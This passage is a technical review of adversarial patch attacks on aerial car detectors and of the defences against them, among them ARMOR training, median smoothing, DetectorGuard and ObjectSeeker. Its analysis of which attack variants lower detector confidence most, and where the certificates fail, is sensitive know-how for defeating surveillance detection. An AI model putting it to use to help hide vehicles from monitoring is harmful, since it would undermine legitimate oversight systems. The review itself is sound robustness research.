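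The program sets every pixel outside the labelled boxes to black, which takes the place of the generative network. This removes anything in the background that could mislead the detector, such as a kerb that happens to run beside most of the cars, but it also removes useful context. The program replaces the optimised attack with a patch of random pixels in the middle of each box, and draws new pixels for every pass through the training data. The detector learns to recognise cars with patches on their roofs, but it isn't trained on patterns designed to fool it.

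### Three phases of training

Training starts with a YOLOv3 detector that has already learned to find cars in COWC. The program makes ten copies of each site image and varies their weather and light at random, with snow, rain, fog and autumn colours among the options. It then trains the detector in three phases:

1. Ordinary fine-tuning on complete images adapts the detector to the site and gives the next phase a good starting point.
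2. Fine-tuning on images with black backgrounds makes the detector rely on the cars themselves.
3. Fine-tuning on a mixture of masked and complete images corrects a shortcut that the masking encourages.

The shortcut arises because every non-black region of a masked image belongs to a labelled box. A detector can do well in the second phase by reporting a car wherever it finds any texture, which would cause false alarms all over a real street. The complete images in the third phase show asphalt, walls and trees without boxes, so the shortcut stops working.

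### Results on the side street

The main test uses 780 training images and 63 test images from one stationary street camera. The attacker may use the defender's training images, which makes the transfer attack stronger than most outsiders' would be. Wang and colleagues compared ARMOR with a detector that had only ordinary fine-tuning and weather variation. They also added three defences to that fine-tuned detector: randomised smoothing, the patch-removal filter PAD, and SHIELD, which uses JPEG compression.

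ARMOR's average confidence was 0.92 on clean images, 0.87 with a random patch on the car, 0.73 under the transfer attack and 0.62 under the adaptive attack. The fine-tuned detector, with or without an added defence, had confidence of 0.91 to 0.96 on clean images, 0.31 to 0.48 under the transfer attack and 0.14 to 0.30 under the adaptive attack. ARMOR therefore kept higher confidence under the adaptive attack, where the attacker knew the defence, than the alternatives did under the transfer attack, where the attacker did not. SHIELD's compression removed much of the effect of random pixels but did little against attack patches with less fine detail, which illustrates why an attacker would want smooth patches.

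A detector can still miss cars when its average confidence is above the usual threshold of 0.50. Under adaptive attack, ARMOR's confidence averages 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the values followed a bell curve, about 27% of the cars would fall below the threshold. Under the transfer attack, where the average is 0.73 and the standard deviation is 0.16, the share would be about 8%. These estimates are rough because the values may not follow a bell curve, but a surveillance operator would have to plan for a substantial number of missed cars.

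### What each step adds

Wang and colleagues also trained versions of the detector with some of the steps left out. The table lists each version's average confidence, with its AP under adaptive attack in the last column.

| Training | Clean | Transfer attack | Adaptive attack | AP, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| With weather variation | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
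| With weather and random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Same, plus masked phase | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Same, plus mixed phase instead | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| All three phases (ARMOR) | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

Training with random patches raises the detector's confidence under adaptive attack, but confidence rises most when training also removes the background. Without the mixed phase, the detector then produces so many false alarms that it is hardly usable, and AP falls to 0.64 even on clean images.

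The extra training in the masked phase helps only against an adaptive attacker. A detector that skips it and trains only in the mixed phase does slightly better on clean images and under the transfer attack. Its confidence under adaptive attack is 0.13 lower, but the stress tests below show that changing the attack's settings can shift confidence by at least as much. The table doesn't include a detector trained with masking but without random patches, so it is unclear how well masking would work alone.

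To test their explanation, Wang and colleagues examined the features that the network computes just before its output. If ARMOR makes the detector concentrate on cars, these features should vary in fewer independent ways. Their estimated number of dimensions was 1.64 for ARMOR and 1.74 for the undefended detector, a small difference compared with the standard deviations of 0.54 and 0.57. A second measure, the error in approximating the features with flat local patches, was also slightly lower for ARMOR, at 0.37 against 0.41.

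The comparison weakens this analysis further. The undefended detector had never trained on the side street, so ordinary fine-tuning could account for some or all of the difference. Comparing the defended detector with the fine-tuned one would have separated the two effects. The ablation is better evidence that masking and random patches work, whatever the reason.

### Stronger attacks and missing comparisons

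Wang and colleagues also ran stronger adaptive attacks than the one that left confidence at 0.62. In a stress test, they tried five variations on that attack. A different optimisation algorithm weakened it, leaving confidence at 0.66. Using different training images for the patch lowered confidence to 0.57, as did a change in the score that the attack minimises. Attacking the average detection score instead of the highest one lowered confidence to 0.52.

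The most damaging variation started from random pixels instead of the finished transfer patch, and lowered confidence to 0.48. An attack that starts from a patch made for another detector can apparently get stuck near a pattern that ARMOR already resists. Since 0.48 is below the usual threshold, it is a better guide to ARMOR's worst case than 0.62. It is still only an upper bound on the worst-case confidence, because the team appears to have tried each variation separately, and combining them might do more damage.

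The comparison with the other defences has a different weakness, which favours ARMOR's competitors. Wang and colleagues tested smoothing, PAD and SHIELD by reusing the adaptive patch for the underlying fine-tuned detector, without computing new patches that took the smoothing, filter or compression into account. Such patches could probably lower the scores of these defences further. ARMOR's advantage therefore looks safe on this dataset, but the figures of 0.14 to 0.30 do not show how well the three added defences would withstand patches designed for them.

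Wang and colleagues tried adversarial training through fine-tuning, but found it highly unstable, with poor results in every setting, and left it out of their comparison. This supports the view that a few hundred images are too few, but they didn't report their settings or scores, so readers can't tell whether better tuning would have helped. Patch-based adversarial training can work with more data. *PBCAT* (2025) trained detectors this way on COCO and reports AP of 60.2 and 56.4 for detecting people under two adversarial texture attacks. A robust backbone with a low learning rate, which helped Li, Chen and Hu, would be another useful comparison for an aerial site.

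Wang and colleagues also tested patches on the ground around a parked car. Under a transfer attack, ARMOR's confidence was 0.78, compared with 0.21 to 0.66 for the other defences. The team did not compute adaptive versions because these would have needed over 600 times as much computation as the roof patches. That would hinder some attackers, but it is unknown how ARMOR would perform against one with enough computing power.

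### Another site, a smaller detector and printed patches

All the side-street images come from a single camera, so the test images show the same road and buildings as the training images. A second dataset contains 541 images from a drone over a busy car park, where the background moves constantly. On this dataset, ARMOR's confidence was 0.90 on clean images, 0.73 under the transfer attack and 0.71 under the adaptive attack. The fine-tuned detector's confidence was higher on clean images, at 0.94, but fell to 0.55 under the transfer attack and 0.43 under the adaptive attack. This makes it less likely that ARMOR works only with a fixed background, but both datasets are small and contain only cars.

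The smaller detector, YOLOv11n, was tested with a transfer patch computed on YOLOv3. After ARMOR training, its confidence was 0.68 with and without the patch. After ordinary fine-tuning, its confidence was 0.66 on clean images and 0.55 under attack. This was a mild test, since the patch did little harm even without ARMOR. It shows that ARMOR can work on a network small enough for a drone, but not how well that network would withstand a patch computed for it.

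Wang and colleagues then printed the transfer patch and fixed it to a car roof at the side street. Average confidence was 0.01 for the undefended detector, 0.38 for the fine-tuned one and 0.75 for ARMOR. The figures for the two trained detectors are close to their digital results, so the digital test seems to have been a fair guide to the printed patch's effect. The team did not print an adaptive patch.

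Tests on moving cars revealed a weakness in ARMOR that does not appear in the main results. Because driving fast at the site would have been dangerous, the team filmed three palm-sized model cars with pull-back motors and ran the detectors trained on the side street. Without an attack, the fine-tuned detector had a confidence of 0.95 and ARMOR only 0.65. With a printed patch, they scored 0.23 and 0.59, so ARMOR still resisted the patch better, but it would probably miss more fast-moving cars when there is no attack. Wang and colleagues suspect that masking makes the detector depend on how a car looks, and motion blur makes a car look different from the sharp ones in the training images.

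A developer could add motion blur to the training images, although Wang and colleagues do not report trying this. Until someone does, any site considering ARMOR needs to test clean performance on moving vehicles separately.

### Adversarial training on drone and satellite images

Unlike most aerial defences, ARMOR was tested against both transfer and adaptive patches. In their review, *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection*, Chen and Chu (2024) found that most studies test a defence only against specific attacks or on specific datasets. They also criticise studies for relying on small datasets, low-resolution images and simple models.

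In *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation*, Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani (2025) combined COCO with attacked drone images from VisDrone. They used a YOLOv5 detector to locate objects in the drone images and covered 30% of each object's box with a patch. They trained their own detector, Ad_YOLO+, to detect patches as an additional class while still finding the objects underneath. Each training batch contained 80% clean and 20% attacked images.

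Gu and colleagues report that Ad_YOLO+ reached an AP of 71.4 on tracked objects in a flight simulator, compared with 8.8 for an ordinary YOLOv5s. Ad_YOLO+ builds on YOLOv5x, a much larger network than YOLOv5s, so part of this gain may come from the network's size rather than the defence. A fair comparison would train the same network with and without the attacked images.

Gu and colleagues also use "adaptive" in a different sense, for a patch that changes its size and position to follow an object from frame to frame. They computed their patches on standard YOLOv5 detectors, so these are transfer attacks on Ad_YOLO+. Training also uses patches prepared in advance, with no search for new ones as the detector improves. An attacker could look for a pattern that hides the car without resembling the patches the detector has learned to report. The team warns that earlier detectors trained this way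 mostly block attacks similar to those they trained on.

*Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness* (2025) reports tests on PASCAL VOC and the DIOR collection of satellite and aircraft images. Its loss balances robustness across classes so that training does not protect only common objects. The paper reports a substantial gain in mAP under PGD, while accuracy on clean images stayed high. PGD normally changes the whole image, so this gain is weak evidence of robustness to a printed patch on a vehicle. *Adversarial Training for Aerial Disaster Recognition* (2025) also trains against PGD, but its networks classify whole images, so there are no boxes for an attacker to suppress.

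### Federated training for runway detection

A group of operators could ease the shortage of labelled images by training a detector together. In federated learning, each operator, or client, keeps its images, trains on them locally and sends only weight changes to a central server, which combines them. In *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, Li, Angelov and colleagues combined this approach with adversarial training on runway images from LARD.

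They started with a large vision transformer already trained on 35,000 images of road lanes, which resemble runways. Its 307 million weights stayed fixed. Each client trained only the final output layer and the factors that scale and shift the network's features, so the system had 7.4 million adjustable values. Clients trained on pairs of clean and attacked images. The network normalised the two versions separately because their features have different distributions.

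Li and colleagues simulated five clients and gave each 2,800 randomly chosen images. They tested the combined model on 2,221 synthetic images and 103 real ones, using seven attack algorithms. They scored the model by its average error over six values: the aircraft's distance along the approach, two angles that give its position relative to the runway, and its yaw, pitch and roll.

Without adversarial training, federated learning or the scale-and-shift factors, the error under attack was 52.5% on synthetic images and 59.1% on real ones. The full method reduced it to 21.4% and 29.0%, close to its errors of 19.5% and 26.3% on clean images. With the full method, the error was about 7 points higher on real images than on synthetic ones, while the attacks raised it by less than 3 points. Realistic training images may therefore help this model more than further protection against these attacks.

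Adversarial training accounts for much of the improvement. When Li and colleagues removed it and kept the other components, the error on attacked synthetic images rose from 21.4% to 43.9%. Removing only federated learning raised the error to 34.8%. The second result is harder to interpret, because the parameter count suggests that the version without federated learning was a single client's model. If that model was trained on 2,800 images rather than 14,000, federated learning may have helped only because it used more data.

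The random division of images also made the five clients unusually similar. Real operators would have different airports, cameras and weather, so their weight changes might conflict. Li and colleagues used the same attack algorithms in training and testing, and did not include patches. The low error under attack is therefore evidence of robustness only to the kinds of digital image changes used in training, which require access to the aircraft's image data. Li and colleagues also left out AP and IoU, so their results cannot be compared with the detection scores in other studies.

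### Combining sensors without retraining

Chen and Chu, in *Adversarial Defense in Aerial Detection*, a 2023 workshop paper, propose a defence for operators who have no time or data to retrain a detector. Their Adaptive Defense Pipeline combines a normal camera, an infrared camera and a synthetic aperture radar, which forms images from radio echoes. It computes

P = α·P_optical + β·P_infrared + γ·P_radar

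where each P on the right is one sensor's confidence that a target is present, and the weights α, β and γ add up to 1. Rain and cloud reduce the weights of the two cameras, and higher temperatures increase the weight of the infrared camera. If P reaches a chosen threshold, a person checks the images.

Combining sensors is sensible because a printed pattern that fools a normal camera may not fool radar. However, Chen and Chu tested the idea in a commercial wargame, without attacking a detector. They drew each sensor's success rate at random between about 40% and 60%. With a threshold of 45%, the optical camera found the target in 5 of 10 runs, the infrared camera in 6, the radar in 8 and the combination in 9.

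Averaging alone can explain this result. Without the small weather corrections, each sensor's value is a random number between 40 and 60, which exceeds 45 in 75% of cases. The average of three such numbers stays closer to 50 and exceeds 45 in about 93% of cases. With a threshold of 55, the effect would reverse, since a single sensor would exceed it in 25% of cases and the average in only 7%. The simulation also draws the three values independently, which assumes the attacker cannot fool several sensors together. Chen and Chu themselves note, however, that attack methods for colour images can also work on infrared ones.

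### Weather benchmarks and what they say about attacks

Weather and camera faults are easier to simulate than a determined attacker, and the benchmarks for them are larger. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* applies 19 kinds of corruption, including sensor noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to the DOTA test images at five severity levels. Its second benchmark uses clouds taken from 30 sections of satellite images. The paper tests detectors trained only on clean images and reports what share of their clean-image AP they keep.

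Among eleven detectors, those designed to recognise an object regardless of its orientation and those with stronger backbones were more robust. On the results page of *DOTA-C*, the benchmark with 19 corruptions, a RoI Transformer detector with a large transformer backbone scored 77.6 AP on clean images and averaged 47.5 on corrupted ones, keeping 61% of its clean score. Under clouds it kept 86%. A version trained with random rotations had almost the same clean score, 76.4, but kept only 54% under corruption and 80% under clouds. A developer who compared only clean scores would have little reason to choose the first.

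Other teams have built similar benchmarks. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) adds seven kinds of natural noise to DOTA, and *NIRNet* (2025) introduces a cloudy version of DIOR. On the cloudy images, the *NIRNet* network, which was designed for clouds, scored 2.16 mAP points higher than a strong existing detector, a modest gain for a specialised design.

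Training on corrupted images can also improve detection in real flights. Arsenos and colleagues fine-tuned their eight models for detecting other aircraft on artificially corrupted images, then tested them on 10,641 images from their own flights with two drones. All eight improved, by an average of 4.8 points of AP. YOLOv5 gained the most, rising from 37.3 to 48.6, while DiffusionDet gained less than a point. On the original clean test images, no model lost more than 3 points.

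Performance on artificially corrupted images was a weaker guide to which detector would do best on the real flights. Before this fine-tuning, YOLOv8 ranked third of eight on corrupted images but seventh on the flights, while DETR ranked seventh on corrupted images and third on the flights. Arsenos and colleagues conclude that detectors that resist corruption also perform well on new data, and they name only CenterNet2 as an exception, but these two reversals suggest that the connection is weak.

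None of these benchmarks includes an attacker, so the side-street experiments are more direct evidence on whether protection against weather also protects against patches. In those experiments, weather variation raised AP under adaptive attack from 0.27 to 0.95, because the attacked cars now ranked above almost everything that was not a car. The detector's confidence in them stayed almost as low as before, so the gain helps only a defender who lowers the confidence threshold.

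Bad weather can also interfere with the attack. When Wang and colleagues added random simulated weather to the test images, the fine-tuned detector's confidence under adaptive attack rose from 0.14 to about 0.35. ARMOR's confidence under attack fell from 0.62 to 0.54, and its clean confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.85. The weather effects came from the same list used in training, so neither detector was tested in unfamiliar conditions. Testing the fine-tuned detector only in rain or fog would have made the adaptive patch look much less dangerous than it is on a clear day.

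## Guarantees from smoothing and masking

A stronger attack might still lower ARMOR's confidence more than the attacks its developers tested. A certificate removes this doubt for attacks within its threat model. *LipSSD* lists three ways to get such guarantees for detectors: formal verification, randomised smoothing, and limits on how fast a network's output can change with its input. For patch attacks, the main method is to mask parts of the image. Smoothing and masking can use an existing detector of any size without modifying it, because they only run it many times on altered copies of each image.

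### Smoothing a classifier

Researchers first developed randomised smoothing for classifiers. The method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, with standard deviation σ on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. The classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the output. A small attack hardly changes the collection of noisy copies, so it can't greatly change how often each label appears.

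*Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the size of the guarantee as

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the most common label, and p₂ is an upper bound on the share that get the runner-up. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its centre, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.1 and σ = 0.25, r is 0.32, so no change to the image with a Euclidean length below 0.32 can alter the label. The Euclidean length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values.

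### The median of each box coordinate

A detector's output includes coordinates, which can't be decided by majority vote. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains that averaging them over the noisy copies gives a weak guarantee, because the bound on an average depends on the whole range of values the coordinate could take. Even if every noisy copy of an image 416 pixels wide puts a car's left edge at pixel 208, the bound for σ = 0.25 and an attack of length 0.36 guarantees only that the average stays between pixels 31 and 385.

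Chiang and colleagues use the median instead, because a few extreme values hardly affect it. They prove that, for any attack shorter than ε, the median on the attacked image stays between two percentiles of the results on the clean image:

lower percentile = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.5) − ε/σ)

upper percentile = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.5) + ε/σ)

When ε = σ, the percentiles that bound the median are Φ(−1) and Φ(1), or the 15.9th and 84.1st, because Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0. For example, a detector might place a car's left edge at pixel 118 or lower in 15.9% of the noisy copies of a clean image, and at 123 or lower in 84.1%. No attack within ε can then move the median below 118 or above 123.

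This works because an attack shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. A shift of one standard deviation can reduce the share of copies with some property from 84.1% to no lower than 50%. The predicted edge is at 123 or lower in 84.1% of the clean image's copies, so it is still there in at least half of the attacked image's copies, and the median cannot exceed 123.

The guaranteed range is narrow when the detector gives similar results on the noisy copies. It widens as ε grows, and at ε = 2σ it runs from the 2.3rd to the 97.7th percentile, where a few outliers can make it much wider. More noise brings the percentiles closer to the median for a given ε but also makes the detector less accurate.

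Each of the four box coordinates gets its own range. The program tries all 16 combinations of their extreme values and takes the lowest IoU with the hand-drawn box. A detection counts as certifiably correct if this IoU exceeds 0.5 and the label, which the program treats as a fifth coordinate, cannot change. Small objects fail this check more easily. If every edge of a box of 20 by 10 pixels can move by 2 pixels, the worst case is a box of 16 by 6 pixels with an IoU of 0.48. For a box of 200 by 100 pixels, the same movement gives a worst-case IoU of 0.94.

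The program also has to match boxes across the noisy copies. If one copy has no box for a car, every later box moves up the list, and the median mixes coordinates from different cars. Chiang and colleagues reduce this problem by sorting the boxes by position and dividing them into bins by label and by cell of a three-by-three grid. A missing box then affects the order only within its own bin. In an aerial image of a car park, each bin could hold dozens of cars with the same label, so mismatches would probably be more common than in everyday photographs.

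### Results on COCO

Chiang and colleagues tested YOLOv3 on 5,000 COCO images, smoothing its predictions over 2,000 noisy copies of each image (σ = 0.25). Smoothing lowered AP on clean images from 48.7 to about 32. Certified AP, a lower bound on AP under any attack of size up to ε = 0.36, was 4.2.

Even these figures required a denoising network, which removes much of the noise before the detector receives the image. The proof still holds because it applies to the denoiser and detector together. Without the denoiser, clean AP was 9.5 and certified AP was 0.4. Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN scored slightly higher than YOLOv3 before smoothing, but their certified AP was only 1.5 and 1.7.

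The guarantee is statistical, because 2,000 copies give only an estimate of the true percentiles. For ε = 0.36, the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles are about the 150th and 1,850th of the sorted results. Chiang and colleagues require 99.999% confidence in each bound, so they use roughly the 100th and 1,900th results as the limits instead.

They also tested attacks of different sizes on the first 500 images, using an objectness threshold of 0.8. Without an attack, precision was 89.3% and recall 16.1%.

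| Attack length ε | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 63.1% | 13.5% |
| 0.25 | 41.4% | 10.8% |
| 0.36 | 28.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.50 | 15.8% | 6.8% |

Precision falls faster than recall because its calculation includes every false box that an attack might create, and that number grows quickly with ε.

The true performance under attack may be much better than these lower bounds. Chiang and colleagues ran a 20-step attack on the smoothed detector, and recall fell by only 1.1%. They conclude that their bound is loose. But the attack may have been weak, since it estimated each gradient from only five noisy copies.

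### Why the guarantee does not reach patches

A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 colour values. Changing each of them by 0.5 moves the image a Euclidean distance of √(7,500 × 0.5²), or about 43. The largest attack in the table has a length of 0.50, enough to change a single colour value by half its range.

Adding more noise would not solve this, because the amount needed to cover the patch would hide the whole scene. With the same percentiles as in the main test, σ would have to be about 30, while colour values range only from 0 to 1.

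The guarantee does not cover even the faint perturbations in the adversarial training experiments. A change of length 0.36, spread evenly over a 416 by 416 pixel image, moves each colour value by about an eighth of one of its 255 steps. Moving every value by 8 steps gives a length of about 23.

Smoothing can cover larger changes if a few numbers describe them. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies vehicle detectors that combine a camera with a laser scanner against rotations and shifts of the vehicle ahead. Rotating the vehicle changes too many pixels for an ordinary smoothing certificate, but a single angle describes the rotation. The method divides the permitted angles into small steps, computes a median-smoothing bound at each step and keeps the worst result. In a driving simulator, *COMMIT* reports certified detection accuracy of up to 100% and certified IoU of up to 53.23%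 under rotation. The method assumes that the end points of each small step distort the image at least as much as the angles between them. The paper checks this assumption by experiment.

A similar method might cover small changes in a drone's viewing angle. It would not work for a patch that can contain anything, because its 7,500 colour values have too many possible combinations to divide into a manageable number of steps.

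### Alerts from DetectorGuard

Patch certificates assume that an attacker can change only a limited area of the image, but by any amount. *DetectorGuard*, the first method to provide one for detectors, runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates objectness across the image. Each feature in the second network depends on only a small part of the image, its receptive field, so a small patch can corrupt only some of the features. If the patch is p pixels wide, the receptive field is r pixels wide and the features are s pixels apart, the patch can corrupt at most (p + r − 1)/s features in each direction, rounded up. With p = 32, r = 33 and s = 8, that is 8 by 8 features, out of about 52 by 52 in an image 416 pixels wide. The network then clips or masks suspicious features before combining them, so corrupted ones cannot dominate the result.

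If the second network finds an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alert. If the detector has drawn a box where the second network finds nothing, the system keeps the box, which protects performance on clean images. For a certified object, the system guarantees that one patch of a stated size cannot prevent both the box and the alert. After an alert, the operator knows something may be wrong but still needs another way to find the vehicle.

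False alerts add to the operator's work. In Xiang and colleagues' tests with the YOLOR detector, *DetectorGuard* raised false alerts on 5.2% of clean PASCAL VOC images and 2.4% of clean COCO images. At 10 frames per second, the lower rate would mean about 14 false alerts a minute.

### ObjectSeeker step by step

*ObjectSeeker* does not use alerts. It processes each image in five steps:

1. The program lays 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal lines across the image.
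2. For each line, it blacks out one side of the image and runs the detector, then does the same with the other side. This gives 120 masked images, and a run on the complete image brings the total to 121.
3. It removes duplicates. A box from a masked image goes if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box with the same label from the complete image.
4. It groups the remaining boxes that largely cover one another and merges each group.
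5. It returns the merged boxes together with all the boxes from the complete image.

Suppose a patch lies on the road to the left of a car. If one of the vertical lines runs between them, blacking out everything left of the line removes the whole patch and leaves the car intact. If the patch is on the car, blacking out the patch's side of a line beside it can still leave part of the car visible.

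The proof depends on these masked images. If a mask covers the whole patch, it blacks out every pixel the attacker can change, so the detector receives the same input and returns the same boxes with or without the attack.

An attacker who knows the defence could still try to get a good box removed in the third step, by creating a false box on the complete image. To do so, the false box must contain more than 60% of the good one, and it then has to cover part of the car itself. Xiang and colleagues calculate how large this part must be. If b_m is the good box from the masked image, b_gt the hand-drawn box and τ = 0.6 the removal limit, some box in the output always covers more than this share of the object:

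(τ · |b_m| − |b_m \ b_gt|) / |b_gt|

The bars stand for areas, and b_m \ b_gt is the part of the good box outside the object. If a car occupies 200 pixels and the good box covers 120 of them, the share is 0.6 × 120/200 = 0.36. If the box also covers 40 pixels of road, the share drops to (0.6 × 160 − 40)/200 = 0.28.

To certify an object, a separate program checks every patch position in the threat model. For each position, it searches for a mask that covers the patch and a box on the masked image for which the formula gives more than a chosen threshold T. If the search fails at any position, the object gets no certificate. The check uses no random sampling, so its result doesn't have the small chance of error that median smoothing has.

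### How little an IoA certificate requires

Xiang and colleagues express their guarantee in terms of intersection over area (IoA), the share of the real object that a detected box covers:

IoA(b_gt, b′) = |b_gt ∩ b′| / |b_gt|

A certificate means that some box b′ with the right label always has an IoA above T. Xiang and colleagues set T to 0 in their main results, so any overlap is enough. IoA also does not penalize excess area, so a box around the entire image has an IoA of 1 for every object with its label. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and point out that a detector that always returned such boxes would score badly on clean images, where they measure AP with the usual IoU.

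They suggest that T = 0 could be good enough for counting objects, but that is doubtful for crowded aerial scenes. A single box around a row of 20 parked cars would satisfy the guarantee for all 20, but a program that counts boxes would report one car.

Requiring more coverage greatly reduces certified recall against patches on the object. On PASCAL VOC, with YOLOR, it is 18.0% at T = 0 but averages about 4.4% over all values of T. A variant of *ObjectSeeker* guarantees position, with an IoU above 0.5, for 48.3% of objects on PASCAL VOC and 37.8% on COCO, but only against patches far from the object, so it does not protect a car with a patch on its roof.

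The certificates also cover only hiding attacks. Because the output includes every box from the complete image, an attacker can still add phantom cars.

### Certified recall on everyday photographs

Xiang and colleagues compared *ObjectSeeker* with *DetectorGuard* for one square patch covering 1% of the image. "Far" patches are more than 10% of the image's height and width away from the object, "over" patches overlap its box, and "close" patches are in between. The table gives their results with YOLOR at T = 0. KITTI is a set of road scenes photographed from a car.

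| Images | Defence | Clean AP | Certified recall, far | Close | Over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | None | 94.3 | – | – | – |
| PASCAL VOC | *DetectorGuard* | 93.0 | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| PASCAL VOC | *ObjectSeeker* | 92.9 | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO | None | 70.3 | – | – | – |
| COCO | *DetectorGuard* | 69.6 | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO | *ObjectSeeker* | 69.3 | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
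| KITTI | None | 93.2 | – | – | – |
| KITTI | *DetectorGuard* | 93.0 | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| KITTI | *ObjectSeeker* | 92.9 | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |

*ObjectSeeker* certifies more objects than *DetectorGuard* in every case, even though its guarantee is stricter. Its guarantee covers the label, while *DetectorGuard*'s does not and allows an alert instead of a detection. Both lower clean AP by little more than one point at most, far less than adversarial training or median smoothing does.

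The last column matters most for a patch on a car roof, and it has the lowest figures. On COCO, Xiang and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that the detector found 60% of the objects in clean images. The certified recall of 15.5% is therefore about a quarter of the objects found. A larger patch lowers the figure for "over" patches further but barely changes the other two.

An object without a certificate may still be hard to hide. The certificate assumes that the attacker can set every pixel in the patch to any value, regardless of the limits of printing, lighting and cameras. Xiang and colleagues therefore call their certification over-conservative for physical attacks. A roof patch may fail to hide many more cars than the table suggests, but *ObjectSeeker* doesn't prove this for the uncertified cars.

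### Small vehicles and large images

A brief search found no tests of certified detection on aerial images. But the way *ObjectSeeker* works gives strong reasons to expect lower certified recall on such images, especially for patches on the vehicles themselves.

Object size causes the first difficulty. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a patch with 1% of the area measures 100 by 100 pixels and can cover several cars. According to Xiang and colleagues, 47.2% of COCO objects are smaller than 1% of the image, and a patch that can go anywhere can cover them completely. This threat model makes little sense for aerial images, since an attacker who can cover several cars with a sheet needs no computed pattern. An evaluator could instead set the patch size to that of a roof, because the defence works the same way for any patch.

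The lines are then too far apart. Thirty lines across 1,000 pixels leave gaps of about 33 pixels, while a car in xView is about 15 pixels long. If a patch covers the middle half of the length and width of a 15-by-15-pixel box, a useful line has to pass through one of the strips beside the patch, each less than 4 pixels wide. If cars lie at random positions relative to the lines, about 60% of them have no such line. For these cars, every mask either leaves some of the patch visible or hides the whole car, so a certificate is impossible.

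More lines would hit more of these strips but would require more detector runs, and the detector would still have to recognise a car from a strip less than 4 pixels wide. Larger objects, such as aircraft or ships in high-resolution images, are better candidates.

Satellite images can be much larger than 1,000 pixels across. In an image 4,000 pixels across, 30 lines would be about 130 pixels apart, so an operator would do better to cut the image into tiles and defend each one separately. Sixteen tiles of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels need 16 × 121 = 1,936 detector runs.

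### A patch on every vehicle

The main certificates assume a single patch in the image, but several car owners could use the same printed pattern. If the image is split into tiles and the patched cars are far apart, the single-patch guarantee applies to each tile. It does not apply when several patches lie in one tile, as can happen with a convoy or a car park.

Xiang and colleagues ran a small experiment with two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, on 200 PASCAL VOC images. They combined 40 basic masks in pairs so that each combination could remove both patches, giving up to 820 different masks. Certified recall was 51.7% for far patches, 24.6% for close ones and 5.1% for patches over the object. Their program checked only one in 2,500 possible pairs of patch positions, so these figures are estimates that a complete check could only lower.

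Isolating a car with patched neighbours on all four sides takes a combination of four masks, which leaves only a rectangle visible. The 40 basic masks come from ten lines in each direction. These lines allow 4,356 rectangles, and each requires its own detector run. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, even the smallest rectangle would be about 90 pixels wide. In a full car park, it would contain several cars and their patches, so the masks could not isolate one car.

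### Computing cost

Median smoothing needs the most computation of these methods, 2,000 times that of the ordinary detector according to Chiang and colleagues. A detector that takes 10 milliseconds per image would need 20 seconds if a drone ran the copies one after another. *LipSSD* notes that this makes such methods hard to use where delay is critical.

*ObjectSeeker* needs fewer detector runs, and users can reduce them further by using fewer lines. With ten lines in each direction, or 41 runs, Xiang and colleagues measured 771 milliseconds per image on one workstation graphics card and 117 on eight. Shrinking the images from 1,280 to 640 pixels reduced the time on eight cards to 40 milliseconds, or 25 images per second. Certified recall against far patches fell only from 58.8% to 58.4% at 640 pixels, but it fell to 41.2% at 320.

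At those speeds, meeting the traffic-monitoring target of 10 frames per second would take far more hardware than a small drone can carry. The default of 30 lines needs about three times as many runs. Shrinking aerial images is also a poor way to save time, because halving the resolution reduces a car's length from 15 pixels to 7 or 8.

*DetectorGuard* takes only about twice as long to run as the ordinary detector. In the comparison by Xiang and colleagues, it gives better certified recall than *ObjectSeeker* when the system can handle less than about 20 times the ordinary detector's computation. An onboard system might therefore have to use *DetectorGuard* and accept its alerts and weaker certificates.

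Certified defences for classifiers involve the same trade-off. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that many strong patch defences need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model. Its method runs the first layers of a network once, with small receptive fields, and repeats only the later layers with different parts of the features masked. Developers can choose where to divide the network, and the fastest versions run about as quickly as an undefended classifier. A detector built this way would be attractive for drones, but it would also need a proof that covers bounding boxes.

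Other work aims to reduce the computation that smoothing needs, again for classifiers. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) looks for efficient substitutes for full certificates. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network. On CIFAR-10, for attacks whose colour changes add up to at most 3.0, it reports certified accuracy of 81.0%, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its table. The strength of this guarantee presumably depends on how closely the approximation matches the real network. The 3.0 limit is also far too small to cover a patch, since the changes in the 50-by-50 example add up to 3,750.

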